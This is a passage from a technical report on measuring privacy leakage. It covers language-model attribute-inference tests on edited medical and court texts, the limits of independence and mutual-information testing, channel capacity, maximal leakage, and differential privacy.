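An attacker can also fail because the text misleads it. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions that describe patients. One of their editing programs redacts words that reveal a patient's sex, such as "she" or "wife". Another, called SWAP, replaces the same words with their opposites, so "she" becomes "he". The language model GPT-4o-mini then reads the result and gives a probability for each sex.

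They measured leakage as

(p − π) / (1 − π),

where p is the probability the model gives to the true answer after reading the text, and π is the probability it gives without any text. Negative values count as zero. A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 produces a score of 0.6. A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.1 produces a score of 0, as if it had learned nothing.

SWAP misled the model on 74% of the entries about sex, compared with 26% for redaction. Its leakage score was 0.536, the lowest of all the editors scored on the same entries, while redaction scored 0.659. Both scores also include the patients' occupations, which the two programs treat alike. By this measure, replacing the patient's sex with a false one protects privacy better than any of the other edits scored, including redaction.

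But anyone who knows the rule can undo the swap. When Duong and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini about it, the mean probability the model assigned to the true sex rose from 0.252 to 0.769 over 1,513 entries. The text was the same, so it already contained the information before the model was told.

The AUC, a better measure, would have raised suspicion even without the rule. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen man in the collection a higher score for being male than a randomly chosen woman. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. After redaction the AUC was 0.739, and after SWAP it was 0.180, which is further from 0.5. Someone who reversed the model's answers after SWAP would order 82% of such pairs correctly. By distance from 0.5, SWAP came sixth among eight versions of the text. Attack accuracy has the same flaw as the leakage score if a low value counts as privacy. Elazar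 and Goldberg had avoided this mistake by treating an accuracy below 50% as just as informative as one above it.

Knowing the rule doesn't always help an attacker. For all the other editors in the MedQA test, GPT-4o-mini inferred less when it knew the editing rules. Redaction destroys the word, so the attacker has nothing to reverse. An instruction in a prompt also prepares a model less than the training that Meisenbacher's adaptive attacker received.

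Duong and colleagues then asked how much the verdicts on more ordinary edits depend on the attacker. They compared pairs of edited texts and declared one more private only if the difference was statistically clear. When they switched to another family of language models, 124 of 504 verdicts changed. In 119 of them, a difference became clear or stopped being clear, and the other five reversed. In one reversal, on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, neutral rewording ("they" for "he") leaked less than redaction to GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, but more to Llama. Changing the attacker therefore seems to reverse a comparison between two edits only rarely, but it more often changes whether the difference is statistically clear.

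The model also failed on the court judgments for a reason unrelated to privacy. Before any of these edits, the AUC for sex was 0.98 for the first person named in each judgment and 0.32 for everyone else, apparently because the model often answered about the first person when asked about someone else. The AUC for the two groups combined was 0.53. A tester who saw only that number would think the model had learned almost nothing about anyone.

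### A dependence that no sample reveals

All of these failures had a remedy, such as a fresh attacker, a stronger one or one that knew the rule. But a simple example shows that a tester, however thorough, can still miss a leak.

Let the release X be a number drawn at random from 10^12 possibilities, and let the secret Y be yes or no. Someone has tossed a fair coin once for each number and written the results in a table f, so that Y = f(X). Anyone with the table can look up the secret without error, so X contains almost one full bit of information about Y.

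A tester receives 10,000 examples of X with the matching Y, but not the table. These examples form about 50 million pairs, and each pair has a chance of 1 in 10^12 of containing the same number twice. The chance of any repeat is therefore about 1 in 20,000. If there is no repeat, every Y in the sample comes from a separate coin toss. The data then look exactly like data in which Y has nothing to do with X. No test can tell the two situations apart, however much computing power it uses, except in the rare case of a repeat. (This is an average over all possible tables. A tester who happened to guess the right table would of course succeed.)

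With more data, the tester could detect that Y depends on X long before being able to predict Y. Among 10 million examples, about 50 pairs would share a number, and the two examples in each pair would always have the same Y. That could hardly be chance, so the tester would know that X determines Y. But the sample would cover at most 0.001% of the numbers, and for any other number the tester would still guess Y correctly only half the time.

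The table would fill 125 gigabytes, but nobody has to store it, because known cryptographic functions can use a 128-bit key to produce one that looks just as unpredictable. In subliminal learning, the weights a student shares with its teacher act a little like such a key.

In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2020), Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved a more general limit on tests of whether X and Y are independent once a third variable Z is known. If all three variables are continuous and a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent distribution, it also detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time. The test is therefore no better than raising alarms at random, whatever the sample size.

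Suppose that Z is a length, and that X and Y are related in a way Z doesn't explain. Suppose we then replace the digits of Z from the thirtieth decimal place onward with the digits of X. Z now determines X, so anyone who knows Z exactly learns nothing more about X from Y, and X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. But the data look the same as before to anyone who reads only 29 decimal places. If a test limited to that precision must not report dependence in the new data, it can't report the dependence in the original data either.

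The theorem depends on the third variable, Z. Without Z, a tester can shuffle the Y values and compare the real pairing with the shuffled ones, which controls false alarms and still detects many kinds of dependence. With Z, the tester has to assume something about the data. Shah and Peters propose predicting X and Y separately from Z and checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. This works if the predictions are accurate enough, but it misses any dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated.

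In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved that a lower limit on mutual information estimated from a sample, if it is reliable for every distribution, can grow no faster than the logarithm of the sample size. Suppose X is drawn uniformly from 10^12 values and Y is a copy of X, so their mutual information is log2(10^12), or about 40 bits. A sample of 10,000 values without repeats could just as well come from a population of 10^10 values, where only about one such sample in 200 would contain a repeat. The mutual information in that population would be 33 bits, so a tester can't safely certify much more than that. By the same reasoning, certifying 100 bits would take something like 10^15 examples.

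Shah and Peters prove a limit on detecting a leak when other variables have to be held fixed. McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on how large a leak anyone can certify, even when the attack succeeds. Neither theorem gives a reason to think that any particular release leaks. The random table shows something the theorems don't, which is that a failed test can't bring the upper limit on the leak below the full bit.

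### Markov blankets found in data

Critch's boundary around a living system is perfect if two conditional mutual informations are zero. To check this for an actual cell, person or machine, someone would have to test from measurements whether the inside and the outside are independent once the present actions, perceptions and surroundings are known. Most of these variables are continuous, and the theorem of Shah and Peters covers this kind of test.

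Suppose a machine's fan runs fast or slow according to f(v), where v is the machine's memory state and f is a random table like the one above. A researcher who records 10,000 memory states and fan speeds will find no relation between them and may report a perfect blanket. Someone with the table learns one bit about the memory whenever they hear the fan. The opposite error is also possible. If the blanket does screen off the inside, but only through details that the instruments round away, the data will appear to show a leak that doesn't exist.

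Researchers can avoid this by assuming a simple form for the data. For example, if all the variables follow a joint normal distribution, conditional independence is the same as zero partial correlation, and a sample can put an upper limit on the size of that correlation. The blanket is then only as credible as the assumption, and a normal distribution cannot represent parity or random tables. Unlike the objection of Bruineberg and colleagues, this objection applies even if everyone agrees on the variables.

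### What testing is good for

One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of privacy. A test can also show which of two methods leaks less to a range of attackers. Duong found five reversals in 504 comparisons, which suggests that such rankings often carry over from one model to another. Finally, a test can estimate the present risk from attackers similar to the one tested. That estimate is useful for information that soon loses its value, such as the date of a product launch, but much less useful for text that stays online, because later models will be able to read it too.

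How much a failed attack proves depends on details that are easy to leave out of a report. The report should give the attacking model's name and version, and how long it was allowed to reason, since more reasoning can turn a failure into a success. It should also list the information the attacker had, including the protection method, any examples of protected text it trained on, and any list of candidates. When the editing rule is public, Duong and colleagues recommend adding a test in which the attacker is given that rule. They also want reports to include every attacker tried, even those that reverse the result, and to explain how refusals and confident wrong answers are scored.

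The reader also needs to know whether the attacker could have succeeded. One check is to run it on the unprotected text. If it fails there too, its failure on the protected text is not evidence that the protection works. Another check is to plant a leak of known size and see whether the attacker finds it. Duong and colleagues also ask for the smallest difference the test could have detected. For their 144 court judgments, it was between about 0.04 and 0.09 on the leakage score.

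For the Yelp reviews, the claim "the text is anonymous" would then become something like "In 2026, a DeBERTa classifier trained on about 9,000 reviews scrambled by the same program told ten authors apart with an F1 score of 77.5, compared with 94.4 on the original text. We did not test stronger models."

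## What can be guaranteed against an observer of any power?

Testing can't establish an upper limit on how much a system leaks; that requires a proof based on how the system produces its releases. Some of these proofs hold against observers with unlimited computing power, because even a perfect predictor can use only the release and what it already knew.

### The best possible guess

Suppose an observer sees a release and has one guess at the secret. Whichever secret they name, their chance of being right is that secret's posterior probability. They can't do better than to name the most probable one, and choosing at random between several guesses never beats always making the best guess. An observer who does this with the true probabilities is Bayes-optimal. Averaged over all releases y and secrets x, their chance of being right is

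Σ_y max_x P(x) · P(y | x).

For each release, the formula finds the secret most likely to occur with it, then adds up these joint probabilities. No predictor can have a higher probability of guessing the secret correctly than this sum. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) uses the sum to measure how vulnerable a secret is after a release.

In the hook-turn example, with its invented rates, about 95% of the comments that mentioned a hook turn came from Melbourne. A reader who always answers "Melbourne" is therefore right about 95% of the time. No future model can do better without another clue, because the other 5% of these comments came from elsewhere.

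A more capable observer can get closer to this ceiling but can't exceed it. On the ICML reviews, the ceiling for someone who knows how every reviewer writes is at least the 55.5% that Fable reached, so DeepSeek's model had a lot of room to improve, though nobody knows how much Fable has left.

### Three frames of a falling apple

People disagree about how far above human performance such ceilings usually are. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a moral, the stars begin to flicker above an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The flickering transmits pictures at one bit per second, so each picture of 4,194,304 bits takes about a month and a half to arrive. The first few pictures come ten years apart, and by the third, the scientists have a good theory of the physics of the world they show.

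Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, concludes that even Einstein was far from using evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He accepts a limit, since an observer can't expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he objects that people hear "limited" and imagine a limit close to what humans can do.

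*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (titotal, 2023), by a computational physicist, replied that the frames don't contain the evidence. From three frames, an observer could learn that objects exist, that they move in three dimensions, and that they can accelerate. But two apples dropped side by side fall in parallel, which looks like evidence *against* masses attracting each other. The apples do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes about ten billion times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a specially built balance to measure such a force.

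The formula for the ceiling shows why intelligence can't make up for this. If two theories predict the same frames with the same probability, P(y | x) is equal for both, and seeing the frames doesn't change the ratio of the theories' probabilities. titotal illustrated this by opening the post with a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, then revealing near the end that both came from computer graphics projects whose code included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

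A superintelligence might still give general relativity a fair probability because it found the mathematics simple, but that preference would come from its prior, not from the apple. titotal reads the passage as a claim about what the frames would show, which is stronger than saying the theory would come to mind.

The two arguments are compatible on the point that matters for boundaries. Yudkowsky's limit depends on the size of the release, and for a picture of four million bits it is so high that it excludes almost nothing. titotal's argument concerns whether the release depends on the answer at all. If it doesn't, an observer can learn no more about the answer from four million bits than from one. titotal compares this to a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on. titotal also concedes that a real AI system would have far more information than three frames, but pointed out in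 a comment on an animated version posted by Writer (2024) that it would have less computing power than the story's humans.

A designer can limit what any observer can learn about a secret by making the release independent of the secret or by keeping the number of possible releases small.

### Perfect secrecy and what it costs

Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) applied the first idea to encryption. A cipher has perfect secrecy if the observer's seeing the ciphertext does not change the probability of any possible message.

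The standard example is the one-time pad, which Gilbert Vernam described in 1917. According to Stinson's textbook *Cryptography*, nobody could prove it secure until Shannon defined perfect secrecy. To send the PIN 4071, the sender picks four random digits as a key, say 8259, and adds them digit by digit without carrying. The result is 2220, and a receiver who has the key can subtract it to recover the PIN. An observer with unlimited computing power could try all 10,000 keys on 2220, but would get every possible PIN exactly once, with nothing to suggest which was the real one. The program that flips a secret bit if a coin lands heads is a one-bit version of the same cipher.

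Perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message, whatever the cipher. Every message must be able to produce any given ciphertext, or the observer could rule some messages out. Each message needs a different key to produce that ciphertext, because if two shared a key, the receiver couldn't tell which was sent. So there must be at least as many keys as messages.

Each key is also secure for only one message. If the sender encrypts two PINs with the key 8259, an observer can subtract one ciphertext from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the PINs. That cuts the possible pairs from 100 million to 10,000. Stretching a short random seed into a long key reduces how much random key the sender and receiver must share, but the encryption is then no longer guaranteed to be secure against an observer of any power.

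A message encrypted with a one-time pad stays unreadable however powerful computers become, as long as nobody finds the key. But perfect secrecy doesn't help anyone who wants to publish something, because nobody without the key can read the message. A census table or a login program's response necessarily reveals some information to strangers, so its designer can only limit how much.

### Counting the possible releases

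If a system has only m possible releases, seeing one can't multiply anyone's chance of guessing the secret by more than m. The proof takes two lines:

chance after the release = Σ_y max_x P(x) · P(y | x)

≤ Σ_y max_x P(x) = m · max_x P(x).

The first line is the ceiling. The second line holds because the probability P(y | x) can't exceed 1 and the sum has m equal terms. The last factor, max_x P(x), is the chance of guessing right without the release.

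If all four-digit PINs are equally likely, a blind guess is right 1 time in 10,000. One yes-or-no answer about the PIN raises this to at most 2 in 10,000, whatever the question and whoever is asking. Ten answers have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations, so they raise it to at most 1,024 in 10,000.

How close an observer gets to this limit depends on the questions the system accepts. Smith compares testing single values ("Is it 4071?") with asking about size ("Is it above 5,000?"). Ten tests of single values have only 11 possible outcomes, a "yes" to one of them or "no" to all ten. Each well-chosen question about size halves the remaining possibilities.

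| Number of answers | Chance after testing single values | Chance after asking about size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 6 in 10,000 | 32 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 11 in 10,000 | 1,024 in 10,000 |
| 14 | 15 in 10,000 | certainty |

The first row is the same for both, so measuring a single answer would not have revealed the difference.

The bound limits only how much an answer can increase the observer's chance of guessing the PIN. The designer controls that limit, here a factor of 2, but not the chance the observer starts with. People don't choose PINs at random, and if one PIN in ten were 1234, a single answer could raise the observer's chance from 10% to as much as 20%.

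The bound can be useless for a secret that is already easy to guess. Smith gives the example of an election in which each voter chooses between two candidates by a coin toss and the system publishes the tally. With six voters there are seven possible tallies, and the chance of guessing all six votes rises from 1 in 64 to 7 in 64, the full factor of 7 that the bound allows. But an observer who wants to guess only one voter's choice starts with a 50% chance, and seven times that is over 100%, so the bound sets no limit. That observer's chance rises to about 66%.

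### Noise and the capacity bound

Randomized response is a survey method for embarrassing questions. Each participant secretly spins a wheel that tells them to answer truthfully three times out of four and to give the opposite answer otherwise. Nobody can be sure whether a particular "yes" is true, but the researcher can still estimate the share of participants whose true answer is "yes". If 40% of the answers are "yes", that share is about 30%.

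There are two possible answers, so the counting bound gives a factor of 2, which ignores the noise. The proof above replaced P(y | x) with 1, and a better bound replaces it with the largest value it can really take. Write C(x, y) for the probability that the system releases y when the secret is x. The factor then becomes

Σ_y max_x C(x, y).

This is the capacity of the release mechanism. For randomized response, the largest probability of each answer is 3/4, so the capacity is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. An observer who starts at 50% can therefore reach at most 75%.

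The same number limits observers with other goals. Let g(w, x) be the observer's gain function, for a guess w and a secret x. As long as no gain is negative,

best average gain after the release = Σ_y max_w Σ_x P(x) · C(x, y) · g(w, x)

≤ [Σ_y max_x C(x, y)] · max_w Σ_x P(x) · g(w, x),

and the last part is the best average gain without the release. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, proved this and named it the Miracle Theorem. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) calls the capacity "the most robust estimation of leakage" and notes that some prior and some goal always reach it, so no smaller number would be safe for everyone.

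How much a test leaks depends on the observer's goal. The second study by Alvim's group, *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), describes a medical test that detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 7% of healthy people, when 1 person in 125 has cancer. An observer who only wants to guess right as often as possible will guess "no cancer" whatever the result, so the test leaks nothing to them. But its capacity is 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83. For an observer who values finding a patient 124 times as much as correctly naming a healthy person, the test multiplies the expected gain by exactly this factor.

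The capacity bound therefore fixes only one of the observer model's four parts, the interface. No guarantee for a useful release comes much closer to covering every observer.

The bound assumes that the observer cares about the *average* gain. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) shows that other kinds of average can exceed it. Suppose an observer dislikes risk, so that their benefit from a gain grows only with its square root. The certain gain they would accept in place of the gamble can then rise by a factor equal to the square of the capacity (2.25 for randomized response).

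The effect of a given factor also depends on the observer's initial chance of guessing right. Alvim and colleagues imagine a system that holds a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users and reveals the password of one user chosen at random. This multiplies the chance of guessing the entire list by 1,024, from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990, which is still negligible. It multiplies the chance of guessing some user's password by the same factor, from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. For small capacities, the absolute increase is also limited. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) show that a capacity of F can add at most 1 − 1/F to any observer's chance of guessing right, which is 33 percentage points for randomized response.

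### Secrets the designer never thought of

The capacity bound also covers attribute inference, provided the inferred trait affects the release only through the protected fact.

Suppose a company canteen publishes whether each employee prefers fish or meat, with noise added by randomized response. Years later, doctors discover that people who prefer fish are more likely to have a certain disease. Alvim and colleagues mention such discoveries as a reason not to assume that a harmless fact will stay harmless. Each published answer is now evidence about whether that employee has the disease. How strong can that evidence be?

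Let u be the employee's state of health and x their favourite dish. The probability of a published answer y given u is

P(y | u) = Σ_x P(x | u) · C(x, y).

This is an average of the values C(x, y), so it can't exceed the largest of them. The capacity for the disease is therefore at most the capacity for the dish, which is 1.5. Even if everyone with the disease preferred fish and nobody else did, the release could not raise an observer's average chance of guessing who is ill by more than half.

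Issa and colleagues define *maximal leakage* as the largest factor by which a release can raise the chance of guessing any hidden attribute connected with the protected data, and they prove that this factor equals the same sum of maxima. They state it as a logarithm, so a factor of 2 is one bit. The result doesn't change if the observer makes several guesses, accepts an approximate answer, or decides which attribute to guess only after seeing the release.

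The condition about the route is easy to break. If the canteen also published the date of each employee's last update, and ill employees changed their entries more often, the disease would affect the release without going through the favourite dish. The 1.5 would then cover only part of what the canteen publishes.

### A small average can hide a complete disclosure

Suppose each customer of a company has a random 20-bit secret, and a faulty program prints the secret of one customer in a thousand and a blank line for everyone else. The mutual information is 20 bits for 0.1% of the customers and zero for the rest, which averages 0.02 bits. With a million customers, the program discloses about a thousand secrets completely, even though an average that low looks like almost perfect privacy.

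Smith found the same weakness by comparing two programs. One prints a 64-bit secret in full if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The other always prints the secret's last 9 bits. Measured by mutual information, the first leaks 8.17 bits and the second leaks 9, so the second looks worse. But an observer of the first program learns the whole secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second has a 1 in 2^55 chance of guessing it.

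Capacity identifies both faulty programs because it measures guessing directly. It is never smaller than mutual information when both are in bits, and Issa and colleagues prove that no fixed multiple of mutual information is always at least as large as capacity. But capacity is also an average over releases, so it can miss a sufficiently rare disclosure. The table compares three releases from this report's examples, with equally likely secrets in the first two.

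| Release | Mutual information | Capacity | Probability of the secret before and after the most revealing release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit, true with probability 3/4 | 0.19 bits | 1.5 | 50%, 75% |
| 20-bit secret, printed for one person in a thousand | 0.02 bits | about 1,050 | 0.0001%, 100% |
| Whether a comment about commuting mentions a hook turn | 0.0001 bits | 1.001 | 2%, 95% |

The third row uses the invented rates from before, and the secret is whether the writer lives in Melbourne. Hardly anyone mentions hook turns, so an observer who reads every comment for this clue learns almost nothing on average. The few people who do mention one give away their city. Both averages are accurate, but neither measures how much those few people reveal.

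A measure based on averages can even rate an arrangement as safer when it exposes more people. Suppose ten people each answer one question by randomized response. On average 7.5 answers are true, and the capacity is 1.5^10, or about 58. If instead five of them answer truthfully and the other five answer by coin toss, 7.5 answers are still true on average, but the capacity is only 2^5 = 32. The second survey is safer by that measure, although anyone who knows the arrangement learns five people's answers for certain.

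Issa and colleagues state that their measure suits designers who can tolerate a disclosure if it is improbable enough. Designers who can't tolerate one need a limit that holds for every release. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) studies one such "pointwise" measure alongside an average one. The simplest limit of this kind compares how likely each release is under different secrets. If no release is more than r times as likely under one secret as under another, then no release can multiply the probability of any secret by more than r. The value of r is 3 for randomized response and 1,000 for the hook turn, while the faulty program has no limit. Differential privacy is based on a limit of this type.

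### Clocks, repetition and free text

These limits, too, apply only to the interface that the model describes. SSH, a standard program for working on a remote computer, sends each keystroke over the network as soon as the user types it. The encryption hides which key was pressed but not when, and some pairs of keys take longer to type than others. Issa and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Wang, who used these delays to shrink the search for a password by a factor of at least 250.

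The limits also multiply when a system is used again. In the survey of ten people, the chance of guessing all ten true answers rises from 1 in 1,024 to about 58 in 1,024. If one person answers the *same* question ten times with fresh noise, the factor is at most 2, not 58, because a coin toss already guesses a yes-or-no secret correctly half the time. It still gets close to 2, because an observer who goes with the majority answer, and tosses a coin if there is a tie, is right 95% of the time. Ten uses therefore remove most of the protection that the noise gave.

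The counting bound fails completely for free text. Three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10^12 combinations, far more than the number of people on Earth, so the bound does not rule out an observer identifying any one person from three words. A paragraph of 100 words allows 10^400. Excluding nonsense doesn't help, because even if only one in 10^100 of these sequences made sense, 10^300 would remain.

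The capacity bound looks more promising because it never exceeds the number of possible secrets. For a writer who might live in any of 500 cities, the factor is at most 500, which is still enough to go from a blind guess to certainty. To prove a smaller factor, someone would need to know how likely people in each city are to write each possible paragraph. Nobody knows this or can measure it. Issa and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to estimate maximal leakage from data grows almost in proportion to the number of possible releases. Here that would mean something like 10^300 paragraphs, far more than anyone could collect.

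A designer can get a small capacity only by building it into the system. If a help desk can send only eight standard replies, each reply multiplies an observer's chance of guessing the secret by at most eight, even if one superintelligence chooses the reply and another reads it. After ten replies the maximum factor is about a billion, so the desk would also have to limit how many it sends.

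## What can no useful release promise?

No useful release can promise that nobody will learn anything new about anyone from it. The Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius described this ideal in a 1977 paper on protecting personal data in published statistics. By his definition, a disclosure occurs if the statistics let someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could otherwise. The person doesn't have to be in the survey, and the observer may combine the statistics with anything they know from elsewhere.

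This is close to Shannon's perfect secrecy, applied to publications instead of ciphers. Dalenius himself doubted that it was practical. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) quotes him as writing that eliminating disclosure was "not operationally feasible" and would unreasonably restrict which statistics an office could publish. The proof that this goal is impossible came almost thirty years later.

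### A height and a published average

Cynthia Dwork explains the problem with an example in *Differential Privacy* (2006). Suppose a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and an observer has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The observer learns little from this until they look up the average, which gives them Gross's exact height. Leaving Gross out of the database wouldn't have helped, because the average would be practically the same without her.

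Nobody would make the odd remark in the example, but Dwork and Moni Naor proved that a suitable remark exists for any useful release. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives a fuller version of the proof.

The idea is to use the release as the key of a one-time pad. A useful release answers questions whose answers people couldn't predict, and an unpredictable answer can serve as a key. Suppose a town is about to publish four counts that end in 8, 2, 5 and 9, the key that encrypted the PIN 4071 in the earlier example. Someone who knows the data in advance gives the observer the ciphertext, 2220. If the final digits were unpredictable, the ciphertext reveals nothing about the PIN until the town publishes the counts, and then the observer can recover it.

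Real answers aren't perfectly random, so the general proof uses a function called a randomness extractor to condense them into a shorter key that is nearly random. If the release contains random noise, the person who writes the hint can't know exactly which answers the observer will see. The hint therefore includes extra data, similar to an error-correcting code, that lets the observer recover the same key from slightly different answers. Noise doesn't prevent the attack as long as the answers stay roughly right.

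Dwork and Naor compare an observer who has the hint and the release with one who has only the hint. The difference between their chances of finding the secret is at least

1 − (γ + μ + τ + 2^−ℓ),

where ℓ is the length of the secret in bits, γ is the chance that the data contain no secret of that length, μ is the best chance of finding a secret from the release without a hint, and τ measures how far the key is from perfectly random. For a 20-bit secret, with the other three quantities at 1% each, the difference is about 97 percentage points.

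The theorem assumes that the data contain something worth hiding, that the release doesn't already expose it, and that the answers are hard enough to predict. For a 20-bit secret, the answers need somewhat more than 60 bits of unpredictability. A blank page or pure noise fails this condition and reveals nothing. The proof also needs a hint from somebody who knows the data. Dwork and Naor call the resulting adversary "arguably contrived", and the theorem doesn't show how often such hints exist in practice.

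Limiting the observer's computing power wouldn't make Dalenius's goal achievable. If the secret is easy to find in the data, producing the hint and using it both take little computation. This observer is dangerous because of side information, and a far more intelligent observer who lacks the hint may learn nothing about Gross from the same table.

Some dangerous side information is ordinary. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) considers an observer who knows every record except one. If a small firm publishes its exact total salary bill, an employee who knows everyone's salary except one colleague's can subtract the known salaries from the total to find that colleague's.

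Encryption avoids the problem because only the recipient has the key, whereas any reader of a published statistic could be the adversary.

### A promise about taking part

Dwork responded with a different promise, called differential privacy, which she developed with Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith. It compares the release with the one that the same program might have produced if one person's record had been different, rather than comparing what an observer believes before and after the release.

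In the version that Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) use in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, a randomized program K is ε-differentially private if, for all data sets D1 and D2 that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible releases,

P(K(D1) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(K(D2) is in S).

Dwork's version adds or removes a record instead of changing it. Since e is about 2.72, at ε = 1 no release can be more than 2.72 times as likely with one version of your record as with another. In randomized response with a three-in-four chance of a true answer, the factor is 3 and ε is about 1.1. At ε = 0 your record makes no difference to the probabilities, and Tschantz and colleagues point out that this is the same as noninterference. The release is also useless at ε = 0, because any data set can turn into any other through changes to one record at a time, so the release can't depend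 on the data at all.

A statistical office can publish a count this way by adding random noise. Suppose it wants to report how many people in a town smoke. Changing one record changes the true count by at most 1. The office draws the noise from a distribution whose density falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit away from zero, so shifting the true count by 1 changes the probability of any published number by at most that factor. At ε = 1, the published count is within 3 of the true count about 95% of the time, regardless of the town's population.

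An observer's odds for a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If the other records contain no information about you, a release can multiply anyone's odds for a claim about your record by at most e^ε. The table shows the highest probability an observer can reach from three starting points.

| ε | Largest factor for the odds | From 1% | From 10% | From 50% |
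|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 10.9% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 94% | 99.3% |

At ε = 5 the guarantee still holds but offers little protection. The factors also multiply when several people's records change together or when an office publishes several statistics. Ten releases at ε = 1 together allow a factor of e^10, about 22,000.

An observer's computing power makes no difference to any of this. Whatever an observer concludes or does is a function of the release, and the definition limits how much one person's record can change the probability of *any* set of releases, including the set that would lead to a particular decision. Suppose an insurer would refuse Alice in one run out of a thousand, because of the noise, if her record were replaced with a blank. With her real record and ε = 1, the insurer would refuse her in at most about 2.7 runs out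 of a thousand, however it analyses the release.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the more careful argument that side information requires. They take an observer with arbitrary beliefs about the whole data set and compare what this observer would conclude if the program used your record with what they would conclude if it used a fixed default value instead. Using your record changes the probability of the release under each possible data set by at most a factor of e^ε. These probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem, so the two conclusions differ by at most a factor of e^2ε, or about 7.4 at ε = 1. This bound holds for every prior, even if the observer knows all the other records or has Dwork and Naor's hint.

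The definition limits the *ratio* of two probabilities because a limit on their difference would miss rare disclosures, as mutual information does. Such a limit would permit a program that picks one person out of a million at random and publishes their full record. Differential privacy forbids this program because the probability of publishing your record would be zero if the data didn't include it, so the ratio would have no upper limit. A common relaxation adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the definition. If δ is one in a million, the program is allowed again, which is why Kasiviswanathan and Smith advise making δ much smaller than one divided by the number of people.

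### The smoker who stayed at home

This promise doesn't cover the inferences that Dalenius wanted to prevent. Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe a health insurer that learns of the link between smoking and lung disease from a clinical study. The insurer then raises premiums for smokers, including Alice, who didn't take part in the study.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurer put Alice's risk of lung disease at 5% before the study, which didn't include her record, and at 15% afterwards. Its odds have risen by a factor of about 3.4, more than the 2.7 in the table, even if the study was differentially private with ε = 1.

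The table doesn't apply here because it holds only when other people's records contain no information about you. For an insurer who doesn't yet know how dangerous smoking is, each smoker's record is evidence about the danger, and so about every other smoker. If the insurer had already known the true rates, it would have learned nothing about Alice from the study. Comparing beliefs before and after a release therefore makes any discovery about people in general look like a leak about each of them. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies the theory to the 2020 US census, rejects the comparison for this reason.

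### When records depend on each other

Some links between records are much tighter than a shared risk. Suppose the ten members of Bob's household always catch flu together, and a clinic publishes the number of cases in the household with noise at ε = 1. The true number is either 0 or 10, so an observer who guesses "flu" whenever the published number is above 5 will be right about Bob 99.7% of the time. If Bob lived alone, the best such guess would be right about 70% of the time. The clinic has kept its promise in both cases, because replacing Bob's record changes the count by at most one, but in the larger household the other nine records still reveal whether he had flu.

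In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala used problems of this kind to attack the popular claim that differential privacy makes no assumptions about the data. They wanted to hide all evidence that a person had taken part, and this evidence can be spread over many records. In one example, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two connect. Deleting Bob's record does not remove the connection between Alice and Charlie.

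Several later papers stated that differential privacy assumes independent records, or an observer who already knows every record but one. Its inventors denied both claims. Tschantz and colleagues trace the disagreement to two meanings of "change". The first is the effect on the release of altering a single entry in the database. Differential privacy limits that effect, however the records are related. The second is how the release differs between people who have a disease and people who don't. Their relatives' entries would differ too, and limiting that difference requires such an assumption.

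They illustrate this with a mother and son, Ada and Byron, in a survey about a genetic disease. Changing only the entry Ada submits has an effect of at most ε on the result. Changing her genes could have an effect of up to 2ε, because they affect both her entry and Byron's. They connect this with McSherry's distinction between secrets "about you" and secrets "from you", the second of which differential privacy protects.

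### Pufferfish and the return of the observer

An institution that wants to protect secrets *about* people has to specify whom it is protecting them from. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish* (2014), offer a framework for doing so. The designer lists the potential secrets, then the pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart, and finally a set of probability distributions θ. Each θ represents one possible observer's beliefs about how the data arose, including any side information. A program meets the definition if, for every listed pair s1 and s2, every θ under which both are possible, and every release,

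P(release | s1, θ) ≤ e^ε · P(release | s2, θ),

and the same with s1 and s2 exchanged. No listed observer's odds between the two secrets can then change by more than a factor of e^ε.

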